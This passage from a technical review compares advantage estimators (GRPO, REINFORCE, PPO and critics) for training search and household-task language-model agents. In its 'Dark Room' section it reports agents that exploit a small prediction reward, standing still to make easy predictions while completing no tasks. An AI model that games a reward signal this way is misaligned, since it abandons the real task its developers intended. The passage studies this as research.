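Both agents learned to search more on the harder questions, and the GRPO agent searched slightly more on them than the REINFORCE agent. If centring suppressed multi-search strategies, the GRPO agent should have searched less. A third agent, trained with PPO, made almost two searches per single-hop question and was exactly as accurate as the REINFORCE agent, which made one, so searching more does not necessarily mean a better policy.

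GRPO's runs often collapsed in these experiments, whereas the other methods converged. Xu and colleagues suggest that rewards within a group vary so much that the group average becomes a noisy baseline. But GRPO, unlike REINFORCE, also divides by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison does not show whether subtracting the average or dividing by the standard deviation causes the instability.

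### Controls that are still missing

A run with centring but no scaling would separate the effects of those two operations. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports a similar change. It replaced GRPO with the leave-one-out method, which centres without scaling, as one of four changes that improved a 7-billion-parameter research agent. But the replacement also switched from rollouts of an older policy to fresh ones, so either removing the scaling or using fresh rollouts could have helped.

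With other tools, removing the division by the standard deviation lowered accuracy. *SeeUPO* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on two tool-use benchmarks and subtracted the group mean in every run. Average accuracy was 47.1% without division, 60.3% with division by the group's standard deviation and 60.8% with division by the batch's. Division also makes the updates larger, which may account for part of the difference, but these results are not evidence that it causes models to lose strategies.

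Another control would keep ordinary GRPO and add a small bonus for a second and third search. The rise to 2.5 searches could come from weaker pressure between strategies under the blend, rather than from better exploration. If the bonus led to the same multi-hop accuracy, the obstacle would be lack of practice, and comparing similar trajectories with each other would not be essential. Researchers could then remove the bonus and see whether the agent kept searching, as the agents with visual tools kept using them after a stage that rewarded tool use.

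Xu and colleagues tried a weaker incentive. They subtracted 0.1 from the reward if a rollout contained no search and another 0.1 if it contained no answer. Partly correct answers earned partial credit based on how many words they shared with the reference. Without the penalties, training with partial credit collapsed because the agent stopped answering, which earned the same zero as a wrong answer. With the penalties and REINFORCE, the 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 33.1% over the seven benchmarks but only 21.3% on the multi-hop ones. That is far below the stratified agents, but the incentive ended with the first search, so it did not encourage further searches.

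A third control would sort the eight rollouts at random into sets of the same sizes as the real ones. The random sets would have the same side effects of small size, such as giving zero advantage to a rollout alone in its set, but they would still compare agents that searched once with agents that searched three times. If random sorting also improved multi-hop accuracy, the explanation that the real sets help by removing unfair comparisons would fail.

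### Lucky guesses

Wrong credit can also arise among rollouts that succeed. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that an agent may reach the right answer by guessing, and that GRPO then rewards the guess as much as a well-reasoned success. They call this part of the credit *spurious advantage*. They write the success rate on a question as

$$p=p_r+(1-p_r)\,p_g$$

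where p_r is the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning and p_g the probability of getting it right in some other way. With four answer options, a random guess succeeds a quarter of the time. On hard questions, guesses may make up most of the successes, and it is on these questions that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies a lone success.

A search agent's reward depends only on its final answer, so the agent can make redundant or invalid searches and still earn full credit. Wang and colleagues count such searches towards p_g. This is a loose use of "guess", since an agent that finds the right passage after two useless queries has still found it. They measured possible guessing in mathematics, where 56% of their training problems had short answers that a model might guess, but did not measure it for search agents.

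*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe for agents, dropped the division by the standard deviation because of a similar worry about noisy grading. Many of its questions had only one success in eight attempts, and if that success is a grading error, scaling gives the error the weight of a real solution. Search training raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 points on three benchmarks, but no matching run kept the division, so the gains don't show whether dropping it helped.

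Wang and colleagues' remedy, SignBalance, gives every success an advantage of 1 and shares an equal total penalty among the failures:

$$A_{\text{success}}=1,\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=-\frac{n_+}{n_-}$$

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of successes and failures in the group. For groups of eight, this compares with GRPO as follows.

| Successes out of 8 | GRPO: success / failure | Total size | SignBalance: success / failure | Total size |
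|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 5.3 | +1 / −0.14 | 2 |
| 4 | +1 / −1 | 8.0 | +1 / −1 | 8 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 5.3 | +1 / −7 | 14 |

SignBalance multiplies all of GRPO's advantages within a group by the same number, √(n₊/n₋), so it treats guesses and reasoned successes in the same group alike and cannot favour three searches over one. This is equivalent to centring the rewards and dividing them by the group's failure rate, which changes how much each question counts. A question with seven successes counts seven times as much as one with a single success. This reduces the influence of lucky guesses on hard questions, but reduces that of real breakthroughs equally. On easy questions, it penalises experiments heavily. For example, a three-search rollout that fails where seven one-search rollouts succeed gets an advantage of −7.

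Wang and colleagues tested SignBalance on a 7-billion-parameter search agent that could make up to four searches per question. With SignBalance, the agent averaged 37.8% on six question-answering sets, compared with 36.0% for *Search-R1* and 36.4% for the best earlier method in their table. About 70% of the gain over *Search-R1* comes from one multi-hop set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy rose from 27.6% to 35.2%. The paper does not give separate scores for the yes-or-no questions in that set, which would be a good test of the guessing explanation.

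The table also lacks a plain GRPO run. The other methods in it differ from SignBalance in more than the advantage formula, and the best of them adds rewards for individual search steps. Jin and colleagues' GRPO run with the same instruct model averaged 39.6% on these six sets, above SignBalance's 37.8%. The evaluation settings may differ, but GRPO's higher score makes it hard to conclude that the new formula improves on GRPO for search.

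In the mathematical experiments, which do include GRPO, SignBalance raised GRPO's average over eight benchmarks from 34.2% to 36.6% with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 42.8% to 43.8% with a 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model gained most on benchmarks with few possible answers, as the guessing account predicts, but its accuracy fell by three points on MATH-500, which has open-ended answers.

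### When the reward itself favours a strategy

An exact-match reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the agent searched once or three times. But many agents work on tasks without a single right answer, and a reward model, a second network trained to judge quality, scores their behaviour. In a customer-service conversation, the agent may answer at once, ask a clarifying question, report progress or confirm the user's intention before acting. *ARC* (Tong, Tan et al., 2026) argues that reward models prefer some of these styles even when the responses are equally good. If a group of responses contains several styles, this preference affects the advantages, and training makes the favoured style more common.

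The case against comparing strategies is stronger here than for exact-match rewards, because the reward offset between strategies no longer measures only how well they work, and following it can make the agent worse. But the preference for one strategy over another comes from the raw rewards, not the group average, so plain REINFORCE would push the policy in the same direction.

ARC avoids the comparison by adding an instruction to each training prompt to use a particular strategy, such as clarifying first, and sampling the whole group under that instruction. Two language models chose a plausible strategy for each example in advance, and human annotators settled unclear cases. At deployment, the agent receives no such instruction and chooses its own strategy.

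This differs from sorting finished rollouts by what the agent did in them. Since the instruction is part of the prompt, the group mean is a valid baseline by the usual proof. Within that group, the agent does not learn which strategy to choose, and it practises the assigned strategy even if it would rarely have picked it. Tong and colleagues emphasise another benefit, which is that differences between strategies no longer add to the variance of the advantages. As with the variance theorem in *Stratified GRPO*, lower variance in the advantages does not guarantee a less noisy update.

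They trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on τ-bench and τ²-bench, in which agents use tools to serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Averaged over the five tool-use tests, the results were:

| Training method | Without ARC | With ARC |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.4 | 41.7 |
| PPO | 33.6 | 38.4 |
| DAPO | 34.1 | 34.2 |

The gain with GRPO is substantial, but the pattern across methods does not match the explanation well. DAPO hardly gained, although it also compares rollouts within groups, and PPO gained almost five points without such comparisons. The strategy instructions, which the runs without ARC lacked, may have helped in some other way, perhaps by telling the agent which behaviour suited each conversation. ARC also adds an entropy bonus to the training objective, which could by itself preserve some variety.

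When the instruction was removed from 20% of training prompts, the average fell from 41.7% to 33.8%, almost back to the level of plain GRPO. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that groups need a consistent strategy, and they did find more rollouts that departed from the assigned strategy. But if consistent comparison were the only benefit, removing a fifth of the instructions should not eliminate nearly all of the gain. Part of the drop may be variation between runs.

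With a 4-billion-parameter model, ARC raised GRPO's average from 22.3% to 34.2%. The whole gain came from the two retail tests and the telecom test. On retail, the GRPO-trained model scored well below the untrained one, so ARC may have mainly prevented a failed run, as stratification may have done for the instruct search agent. A cleaner test would give both methods the same instructions and vary only whether the group mean covers one strategy or several.

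### Other tools and other ways of sorting

The 2026 conference version of *Stratified GRPO* extends the method to deep-research tasks, in which an agent gathers information over many steps. Zhu and colleagues report gains of up to 12.6 points over GRPO. Other teams have sorted rollouts by different criteria, with mixed results.

*EG-GRPO* (2026) gives search agents credit for individual steps as well as for the final answer. Ideally, it compares a step only with other steps taken from the same state of knowledge. This is a legitimate baseline, because the state comes before the step, but agents that search differently rarely reach identical states. The paper therefore falls back on broader comparisons when it finds no match. Averaging its five benchmark scores shows how much the sorting contributes:

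| Comparison used for step credit | Average score |
|---|---|
| No step credit (GRPO) | 27.3 |
| Identical states only | 30.1 |
| All steps for the same question | 31.6 |
| Identical states, with broader fallbacks | 32.3 |

Most of the improvement came from giving credit to individual steps. Comparing all steps for a question worked better than comparing only steps taken from identical states, scoring 47.1% against 39.4% on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. Requiring identical states makes the comparison fairer, but with few rollouts it can leave too few steps to compare.

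In a system of several agents, it is more natural to sort by agent. *MetaResearcher* (2026) cites a gain of 15.2% on search tasks for Dr. MAS, which normalises advantages separately for each agent. If the system's design fixes which agent acts when, separate averages remove no information about that choice, because the agents don't make it. The result therefore supports separate averages for different roles more than for different numbers of searches.

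In *StraTA* (2026), the model first writes several strategies for a task, then produces several rollouts under each. One set of advantages comes from comparing the strategies, and a second comes from comparing rollouts that follow the same strategy. The first set provides a signal for choosing between strategies, which purely stratified advantages lack.

Resampling failed tool calls has also helped, without stratified averages. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* used web search, a Python interpreter and image zoom as tools. On about 40% of the questions where some rollouts used tools, all of those rollouts failed. The corresponding figure for rollouts without tools was 25%. The method keeps the reasoning before a failed call and resamples the call and everything after it. Sixteen new calls from the same reasoning fell into about three distinct kinds,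 so the policy still had alternatives to try.

The resampled continuations form their own group, and the original reasoning gets credit if any of them succeeds. With models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, average pass@4 over nine benchmarks was 1.8 to 2.8 points higher than with GRPO. Adding 25% more rollouts through resampling also scored 1.1 points higher than doubling the number of ordinary GRPO rollouts. The credit rule changes the objective slightly, because reasoning now counts as successful if one of several tries succeeds. The comparison still suggests that agents can lose a tool-using strategy because they sample too few successful calls, and that extra attempts help most at the point where the strategy fails.

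## Ablations in long household and shopping tasks

A search agent makes a few tool calls per question, but a household or shopping agent may take dozens of actions before it earns any reward. ALFWorld simulates a house in text, with tasks such as cooling a pot and putting it on the stove, and allows up to 50 steps per attempt. In WebShop, the agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits a description. Several teams have removed the division by the standard deviation on these benchmarks. This usually changes little if the agent earns its reward for completing the task. But if developers add a second, very small reward, the division can determine whether the agent learns the task at all.

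### Scaling with task rewards only

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with GiGPO, their method from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. GiGPO adds a second advantage to GRPO's by comparing the actions that several rollouts took in the same state, such as the same page of search results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also ran GiGPO both ways in *AdaStep*, on one of the same models and on a newer one, Qwen3-4B. The success rates below are averages over three seeds, and every run subtracted the mean.

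| Study and model | ALFWorld, scaling | ALFWorld, no scaling | WebShop, scaling | WebShop, no scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.7 | 86.1 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 90.8 | 90.2 | 72.8 | 75.2 |
| *AdaStep*, Qwen3-4B | 88.0 | 88.2 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| *AdaStep*, Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7 | 92.9 | 76.5 | 77.6 |

On ALFWorld the two versions perform nearly equally. On WebShop, the version without scaling scores 1.1 to 2.4 points higher in every comparison, though each gap is within the variation between seeds. Feng and colleagues suggest that scaling exaggerates updates from very hard tasks and lopsided groups. Their results by task type only partly support this. With the smallest model, removing scaling raised success on two-object tasks from 76.4% to 79.5%, but lowered it on cooling tasks, which are also hard, from 79.8% to 71.7%.

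Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GAGPO*, found a much larger effect in the other direction. Their method estimates the value of each state from the rollouts that pass through it and passes credit back from later steps to earlier ones. Without normalisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 93.5% to 84.7% on ALFWorld and from 78.1% to 62.8% on WebShop. However, their normalisation subtracts a group mean and divides by a standard deviation, so this test does not isolate the effect of the division. Removing normalisation also changes the size of the updates relative to a fixed KL penalty.

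### A small reward for accurate predictions

Because success is rare in long tasks, developers often add a reward for individual steps. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied one such reward in 74 training runs, or "arms", and registered predictions in a public file before the corresponding runs finished. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each step, the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. If Φ_t is the score at step t, the extra reward was

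$$r_t=\lambda\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})$$

The coefficient λ was normally 0.1, and completing an ALFWorld task earned a reward of 10. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate scores cancel and the extra rewards add up to λ(Φ_T − Φ_0). This total is at most 0.1, or 1% of the task reward, so it seems harmless.

### How scaling cancels the coefficient

Consider a group in which every rollout fails. With purely binary rewards it would produce no update, but now the rollouts differ in their prediction rewards. Let s_i be the total improvement in rollout i's prediction score, and let s̄ and σ_s be the mean and standard deviation of these totals. All the rollouts have the same task reward C, so the total reward is R_i = C + λs_i. Its mean is C + λs̄ and its standard deviation is λσ_s. The GRPO advantage is therefore

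$$A_i=\frac{(C+\lambda s_i)-(C+\lambda\bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

Centring removes C, and scaling removes λ. For four failed rollouts, this gives:

| Improvement in prediction score | Centring only, λ = 0.1 | Centring only, λ = 0.01 | GRPO, either λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.03 | +0.003 | +1.34 |
| 0.4 | +0.01 | +0.001 | +0.45 |
| 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.001 | −0.45 |
| 0.0 | −0.03 | −0.003 | −1.34 |

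For comparison, a lone success in another group of four gets +7.5 with centring only and +1.73 under GRPO. With λ = 0.1, the best predictor among the failures therefore gets 0.4% as much credit as that success with centring only, and 77% as much under GRPO.

*SAPD* (2026) derives the same cancellation for any small reward added to a shared one. In practice, a very small coefficient does shrink the advantages, because trainers add a small constant to the standard deviation (10⁻⁶ in Wang's runs). In the example, λ would have to fall to about 0.0000045 before the constant halved the advantages.

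Wang's software treated each step as a separate sample instead of comparing the four rollout totals. It computed the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group, up to 200 of them. The coefficient still cancels because it multiplies every step's prediction reward, but one unusual step can get a much larger advantage. The maximum is √(n−1) for n samples, which is 1.73 for four rollouts and about 14 for 200 steps. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in all-fail groups, compared with about 0.1 without scaling.

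Pooling the steps also makes the cap on the total bonus ineffective, because the division uses the spread of the individual step rewards. Wang does not discuss a further problem, which follows from the earlier baseline proof. The score Φ_{t−1} is already fixed when the agent chooses its action at step t, so subtracting it does not change that step's average update. If each step gets credit only for its own prediction reward, the update therefore reinforces actions that lead to a high Φ_t at every step. This benefits an agent that stays where everything is easy to predict, even though its total bonus hardly grows.

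### Collapse and rescue

Eleven runs, nine on ALFWorld and two on WebShop, kept the extra reward throughout and left the scaling unchanged. All eleven collapsed. The ALFWorld runs ended with near-perfect predictions and almost no completed tasks.

Reducing the coefficient did not help, as the algebra implies. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter model ended at 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0% success, and the largest advantages were 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2. Larger groups did not prevent the collapse either. With the number of rollouts per step held constant, success reached zero at step 85 with groups of 4, step 135 with groups of 8 and step 80 with groups of 16. The 8-billion-parameter model reached zero at step 65, before the 4-billion-parameter one, although Wang had predicted that the largest model would collapse last.

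The main ablations used the 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. The training score is the average of the last six checks, each on 32 tasks. The retests ran the final model on 140 games from the standard set and on a set of unseen games.

| Prediction reward | Scaling | All-fail groups | Training score | Retest | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | kept | 49.5 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| yes | yes | kept | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
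| yes | no | kept | 51.6 | 52.9 | 40.7 |
| no | no | kept | 52.6 | 57.9 | 44.3 |
| yes | yes | dropped | 39.6 | 40.7 | 35.7 |

Removing only the division raised the training score from 1.0% to 51.6%. Removing the prediction reward as well gave 52.6%, so that reward had no measurable benefit. Ordinary GRPO scored 49.5%, 39.1% and 51.6% with three seeds, so differences of a few points mean little. Most of the ablations used one seed, but the collapse recurred with a second, and the gap of about 50 points is far larger than the variation among the ordinary GRPO runs.

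The two runs without scaling also beat the baseline in the standard retest, by 10 and 15 points. On unseen games, one scored 1.4 points below the baseline and the other 2.2 points above it. The evidence that removing scaling prevents this collapse is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves an agent that has not collapsed.

Dropping all-fail groups discarded 23% to 77% of the samples at each step. Wang calls the result a partial rescue because the training score stayed about ten points below the baseline. In the standard retest, the gap was only 2.2 points.

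### Why the collapse needed all three ingredients

Without the prediction reward, the rewards of failed rollouts do not reflect how well they predict, so there is no such difference to amplify. Without scaling, the differences remain tiny compared with the task reward. If a group contains both successes and failures, nearly all of the spread comes from the task reward. With one success in four rollouts, the standard deviation is about 4.3, and dividing by it shrinks a prediction advantage of 0.03 to 0.007.

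The process can also reinforce itself. As the agent pursues easy predictions, it completes fewer tasks, which creates more all-fail groups. If the success rate falls from 30% to 10%, the share of groups of four with no success rises from about 24% to about 66%. In the two runs where Wang tracked this share, it eventually reached 100% and stayed there, so the task reward no longer provided a signal to correct the agent's behaviour.

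The algebra assumes that the prediction reward supplies nearly all of the spread in an all-fail group, which may not always have been true. The agents also lost 0.1 for each invalid action. With a coefficient of 0.01, the prediction reward for any step is at most 0.01. If 5% of the steps were invalid, the penalties alone would have a standard deviation of about 0.022 and would largely determine the divisor. Wang did not log how much each reward contributed, so the test of different coefficients cannot separate their effects. The baseline runs are better evidence, because all of them included the same penalty and none collapsed.

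Tests with other advantage formulas suggest that dividing by a within-group standard deviation is what makes the prediction reward dangerous. GiGPO does this, and it collapsed when the reward was added. The leave-one-out method, which compares rollouts without dividing, reached 40.6% with the reward and 44.8% without it. REINFORCE++ uses a batch-wide standard deviation, which stays large even when one group fails completely, and it reached 48.4% with the reward and 55.2% without it. None of the leave-one-out or REINFORCE++ runs showed a sustained collapse, but the differences between their scores are unreliable because there was only one run per setting.

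### What happened to exploration

Wang replayed twelve attempts by a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent and twelve by a healthy one. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for the healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3%, but it completed no tasks. The study's title refers to an old puzzle about why agents that try to minimise surprise do not simply stay in a dark room.

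This resembles the loss of a low-reward strategy. An agent that searches several rooms for a pot sees more unexpected things than one that stands still, so it often makes worse predictions. As long as both fail, standing still earns more prediction reward. Scaling turns that small advantage into a large one before the agent has learned to search well.

Subtracting the mean did not cause the loss, because the rescued runs subtracted it too. Raw rewards also contain the same small preference for predictable behaviour. Ordinary GRPO did not collapse when trained on the task reward and the usual penalty for invalid actions. The study therefore shows that scaling can let an extra reward steer the agent away from difficult strategies, but not that agents trained with GRPO abandon such strategies whenever success is rare.

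Noise accounts for part of the damage. In one run, Wang replaced the prediction scores with random scores of the same variance that the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, about half the baseline, but the agent did not become permanently stuck. The complete collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can earn by changing its behaviour.

In a related result on noise, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when the trainer divides by the standard deviation, the lower bound on the squared error of a question's update is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound, other things being equal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when a noisy reward model graded them, but had little effect when rewards were sparse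 and noise-free.

Removing the scaling no longer helped once the agent had collapsed. Wang resumed one run without it, and success stayed at zero at all eleven checks over the next 50 steps. By then, the policy produced no successes to reinforce. Slowly reducing the coefficient to zero also failed, and success began to decline while the coefficient was still about 0.068. A faster reduction, completed while the agent was doing well, preserved a success rate of 40.1%.

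### Mixed results on WebShop and at 8 billion parameters

On WebShop, the prediction reward was just as harmful, but the all-fail explanation does not directly apply. The task reward is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase matches the request, and Wang reports that strict all-fail groups did not form. With a catalogue of 1,000 products, GRPO succeeded in 60.4% of attempts without the prediction reward and 1.0% with it. Removing the scaling restored success to 59.4%. With 1.18 million products, the agent kept pace with its 29.2% baseline for about 60 steps and then fell to 0.5%.

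Wang's explanation is that task scores within a group were often so similar that the prediction reward accounted for most of the spread in reward. All-fail groups would then be the extreme case of a more general problem. This is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed from the study because the spreads of task scores and prediction rewards were not logged separately.

Wang also trained the model to reproduce the correct predictions as text instead of rewarding it for them, which bypasses the advantage formula. On ALFWorld, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 60.9% over three seeds, compared with 46.7% for the baseline, but training on shuffled predictions or random words worked at least as well on average. The benefit therefore did not come from learning how the environment behaves. On WebShop, one seed gained 11.0 points and another lost 9.9.

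At 8 billion parameters, two of the three runs trained on correct predictions collapsed to zero, while the third reached 72.4%. None of the three had a prediction reward, so the cancellation cannot explain these collapses. Wang, working alone, used a single model family and trained for only a quarter of the usual budget, so the timing and frequency of collapse may differ elsewhere. The cancellation follows from the formula, so it does not depend on the model.

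### When a small reward needs scaling

Removing the division can also keep the model from learning a behaviour that developers reward. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, models trained with GRPO used the required format in 76.3% of cases with the division and in none without it. Accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%.

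*GDPO* proposes normalising each reward separately before combining them, which raised correct formatting to 80.7% and accuracy to 32.8%. Wang tried a version of this with the prediction reward, capping that reward's contribution at λ. The agent did not collapse, but two seeds scored 27.9% and 32.1% in the retest, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for their baselines. Separate normalisation still enlarges small differences in prediction, so the cap limits the pressure towards predictable behaviour without removing it.

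## Replacing the group average with a learned value estimate

If the group average drives agents away from strategies they have not yet mastered, a different baseline should bring those strategies back. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the *critic*, which learns to predict how much reward the policy will earn from its current situation. For a language model, that situation is everything in its context so far. The critic's prediction can therefore change after every search result, whereas the group average is one number for the whole task.

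### What a critic changes in the running example

Suppose the agent in the running example always searches once and then either answers or makes two more searches. Write V(s) for the expected reward from situation s. Before the choice, V is 0.5. It rises to 0.67 if the agent answers at once and drops to 0.25 if it searches on. GRPO compares the whole rollout with 0.5, including the final answer, although by then the chance of success was only 25%. An accurate critic compares each part with what was still achievable. Without scaling, the four three-search rollouts get these advantages:

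| Part of the rollout | Expected reward at that point | Group average: success / failure | Critic: success / failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to search again | 0.50 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| Everything after it | 0.25 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.75 / −0.25 |

After the decision, the critic has the same effect as subtracting the mean of the three-search rollouts, which is a valid baseline at that stage. For the decision itself, one success and three failures give an average advantage of −0.25 under both the critic and the group average, so both make further searching less likely. A critic may help the agent learn to use three searches, because the later comparisons are less noisy, but on average it discourages choosing them as much as the group average does. In a bandit, where a rollout is a single decision, a perfect critic would equal the policy's mean reward, which is the baseline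 that protects against early commitment.

PPO can also replace part of the final reward with the critic's later predictions, which is known as *bootstrapping*. Leaving out discounting, the advantage at step t is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where r_t is the reward at that step and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the final reward minus V(s_t), as in the table. At λ = 0, the advantage of an unrewarded step is the change in the critic's prediction. Every decision to search again then gets exactly −0.25, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

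This removes noise but relies on the critic being accurate. If the critic estimated the chance of success with three searches at 0.10, the decision would get an advantage of −0.40. If practice made the agent better at three searches, the advantage at λ = 0 would not reflect the improvement until the critic's estimate rose.

### A biased advantage with an unbiased gradient

*SeeUPO* gives a formula for the error in GRPO's comparison at later steps. Let Q(s_t, a_t) be the expected reward after action a_t in situation s_t, so that the true advantage is Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t). In a large group, the average reward approaches V(s_0), the expected reward at the start. Without scaling, the expected GRPO advantage is then

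$$Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_0)=\underbrace{Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)}_{\text{true advantage}}+\underbrace{V(s_t)-V(s_0)}_{\text{bias}}$$

For everything the agent writes after deciding to search again, the bias is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Dividing by the group's standard deviation of 0.5 gives −0.5, which is the cross-strategy offset from *Stratified GRPO*.

*SeeUPO* shows that the bias still has no effect on the expected gradient. At each step, the bias depends on what happened before the action but not on the action itself, so the usual baseline proof applies.

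At the decision itself, V(s_t) is still 0.5 and the bias is zero, so the average of −0.25 there is the true advantage of continuing to search. A critic keeps this average at the decision but removes it from the later tokens, where it is a harmless bias.

The cancellation depends on the trainer not discounting later rewards and taking an ordinary policy-gradient step. *SeeUPO* finds that the bias no longer cancels in general with PPO's clipped updates, so GRPO is no longer guaranteed to improve the policy with each update. PPO keeps this guarantee only if its critic is perfect.

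An imperfect critic adds a bias of its own. If ε_max is its largest error and γ the discount factor, *SeeUPO* bounds the bias in the advantage by

$$\frac{1+\gamma-2\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\varepsilon_{\max}$$

Without discounting, the bias is at most twice the critic's largest error for any λ below 1. Part of it comes from the critic's error about the current situation, which cancels on average, as any baseline does. The rest comes from errors about later situations, which depend on the action and so may not cancel. A critic used with bootstrapping can therefore push the average update in the wrong direction, whereas centring on the group mean does not do so in an ordinary policy-gradient step.

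### More than 1,200 controlled runs

The largest direct comparison is *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). It covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and uses the same policy update rule for both kinds of advantage. In the language-model runs, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, and a 4-billion-parameter agent trained on tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns per task. Hidden tests on the final state of the machine determined the agent's reward.

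The table gives the average test score for each number of rollouts per update. PPO with α = 1.5 relies less on the critic's later predictions than PPO with α = 0.5.

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
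| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO leads when each update uses few rollouts, and the gap closes as the number grows. Wei and colleagues explain this with two properties of the estimated gradient. Its *alignment* c measures how closely its average points along the true gradient of average reward, with 1 as a perfect match. Its *noise scale* ν measures how much single estimates scatter around that average. With B rollouts per update, the expected match with the true gradient is about

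$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

If, for example, GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, and PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000, then with 100 rollouts PPO's match is 0.27 and GRPO's is 0.16. With 100,000 rollouts, PPO's match rises to 0.90 and GRPO's to 0.98. GRPO overtakes PPO because more data reduces noise but cannot correct the systematic error in PPO's critic.

Wei and colleagues measured GRPO's noise scale in simulated control tasks. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged figure learns to run, it rose from 144 for episodes of 5 actions to 4,032 for episodes of 200. This helps explain why critics are more useful in long tasks.

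The closing gap suggests that the group average's problem is noise. In the terminal runs, only the number of tasks per update grew, from 8 to 128. GRPO always used 16 rollouts per task, so the group average stayed equally coarse. If it systematically suppressed useful strategies, GRPO should have stayed behind, but it caught up. The evidence is limited, because each terminal setting had one training run of 200 updates. PPO also still led with the largest batches in three of 18 control comparisons, all in HalfCheetah.

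The methods also differed in more than the baseline. In the language-model runs, GRPO divided by each group's standard deviation. PPO used one rollout per task, so each update covered more tasks. Its critic was trained beforehand and given information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution or the grading tests. In mathematics, withholding this information changed validation accuracy by at most 0.9 points. The control tasks isolate the baseline better, because GRPO only subtracted the mean there. On those tasks, a critic used only as a baseline, with λ = 1, did almost exactly as well as PPO with α = 1.5.

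The study did not measure exploration. It reports scores and gradient directions, but no entropy, pass@k or counts of strategies. Wei and colleagues note that their alignment measure does not rank updates designed to explore. Even an estimate that perfectly matched the gradient of average reward would move the agent in the running example away from three searches.

Xu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter agents settled on one search per question under PPO too, so a learned baseline was not enough to keep these small agents searching more than once. Agents trained with stratified advantages also outscored PPO-trained *Search-R1* agents.

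### Why GLM-5.2 went back to a critic

The Chinese developer Z.ai used GRPO for its earlier GLM models but trained GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, with a critic. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains on one rollout per task as soon as that rollout finishes.

The reasons for replacing the group average are mainly practical. Agent rollouts vary greatly in length, and a group cannot be used for training until its slowest rollout finishes. By then, the policy has changed and the faster rollouts are out of date. Some environments also allow only one attempt at each task. The DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* adds that Z.ai divided very long attempts into pieces that were hard to average. The pieces start from different situations, so their average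 reward is not a useful baseline for any one of them. None of these reasons concerns the loss of low-reward strategies.

Hou and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of GRPO and their critic-based method on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 128 rollouts per update for each. GRPO used 16 tasks with 8 rollouts each and the same clipping rule as the critic-based method. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, accuracy rose from 23.0% before training to 27.0% with GRPO and 29.8% with the critic. On four mathematics benchmarks, where the model could run Python, the critic-based method led by 3.8 to 4.3 points. The two methods performed similarly at first and diverged after about 400 updates. These are single-attempt accuracies, and Wei and colleagues also found PPO ahead on agent tasks at this batch size, so lower noise could explain the lead.

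GLM-5.2's performance is weak evidence of the critic's effect. Z.ai's announcement, *GLM-5.2*, reports a score of 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 63.5 for GLM-5.1. But the developers also changed much else, including the training tasks, and did not publish an otherwise identical model trained with GRPO.

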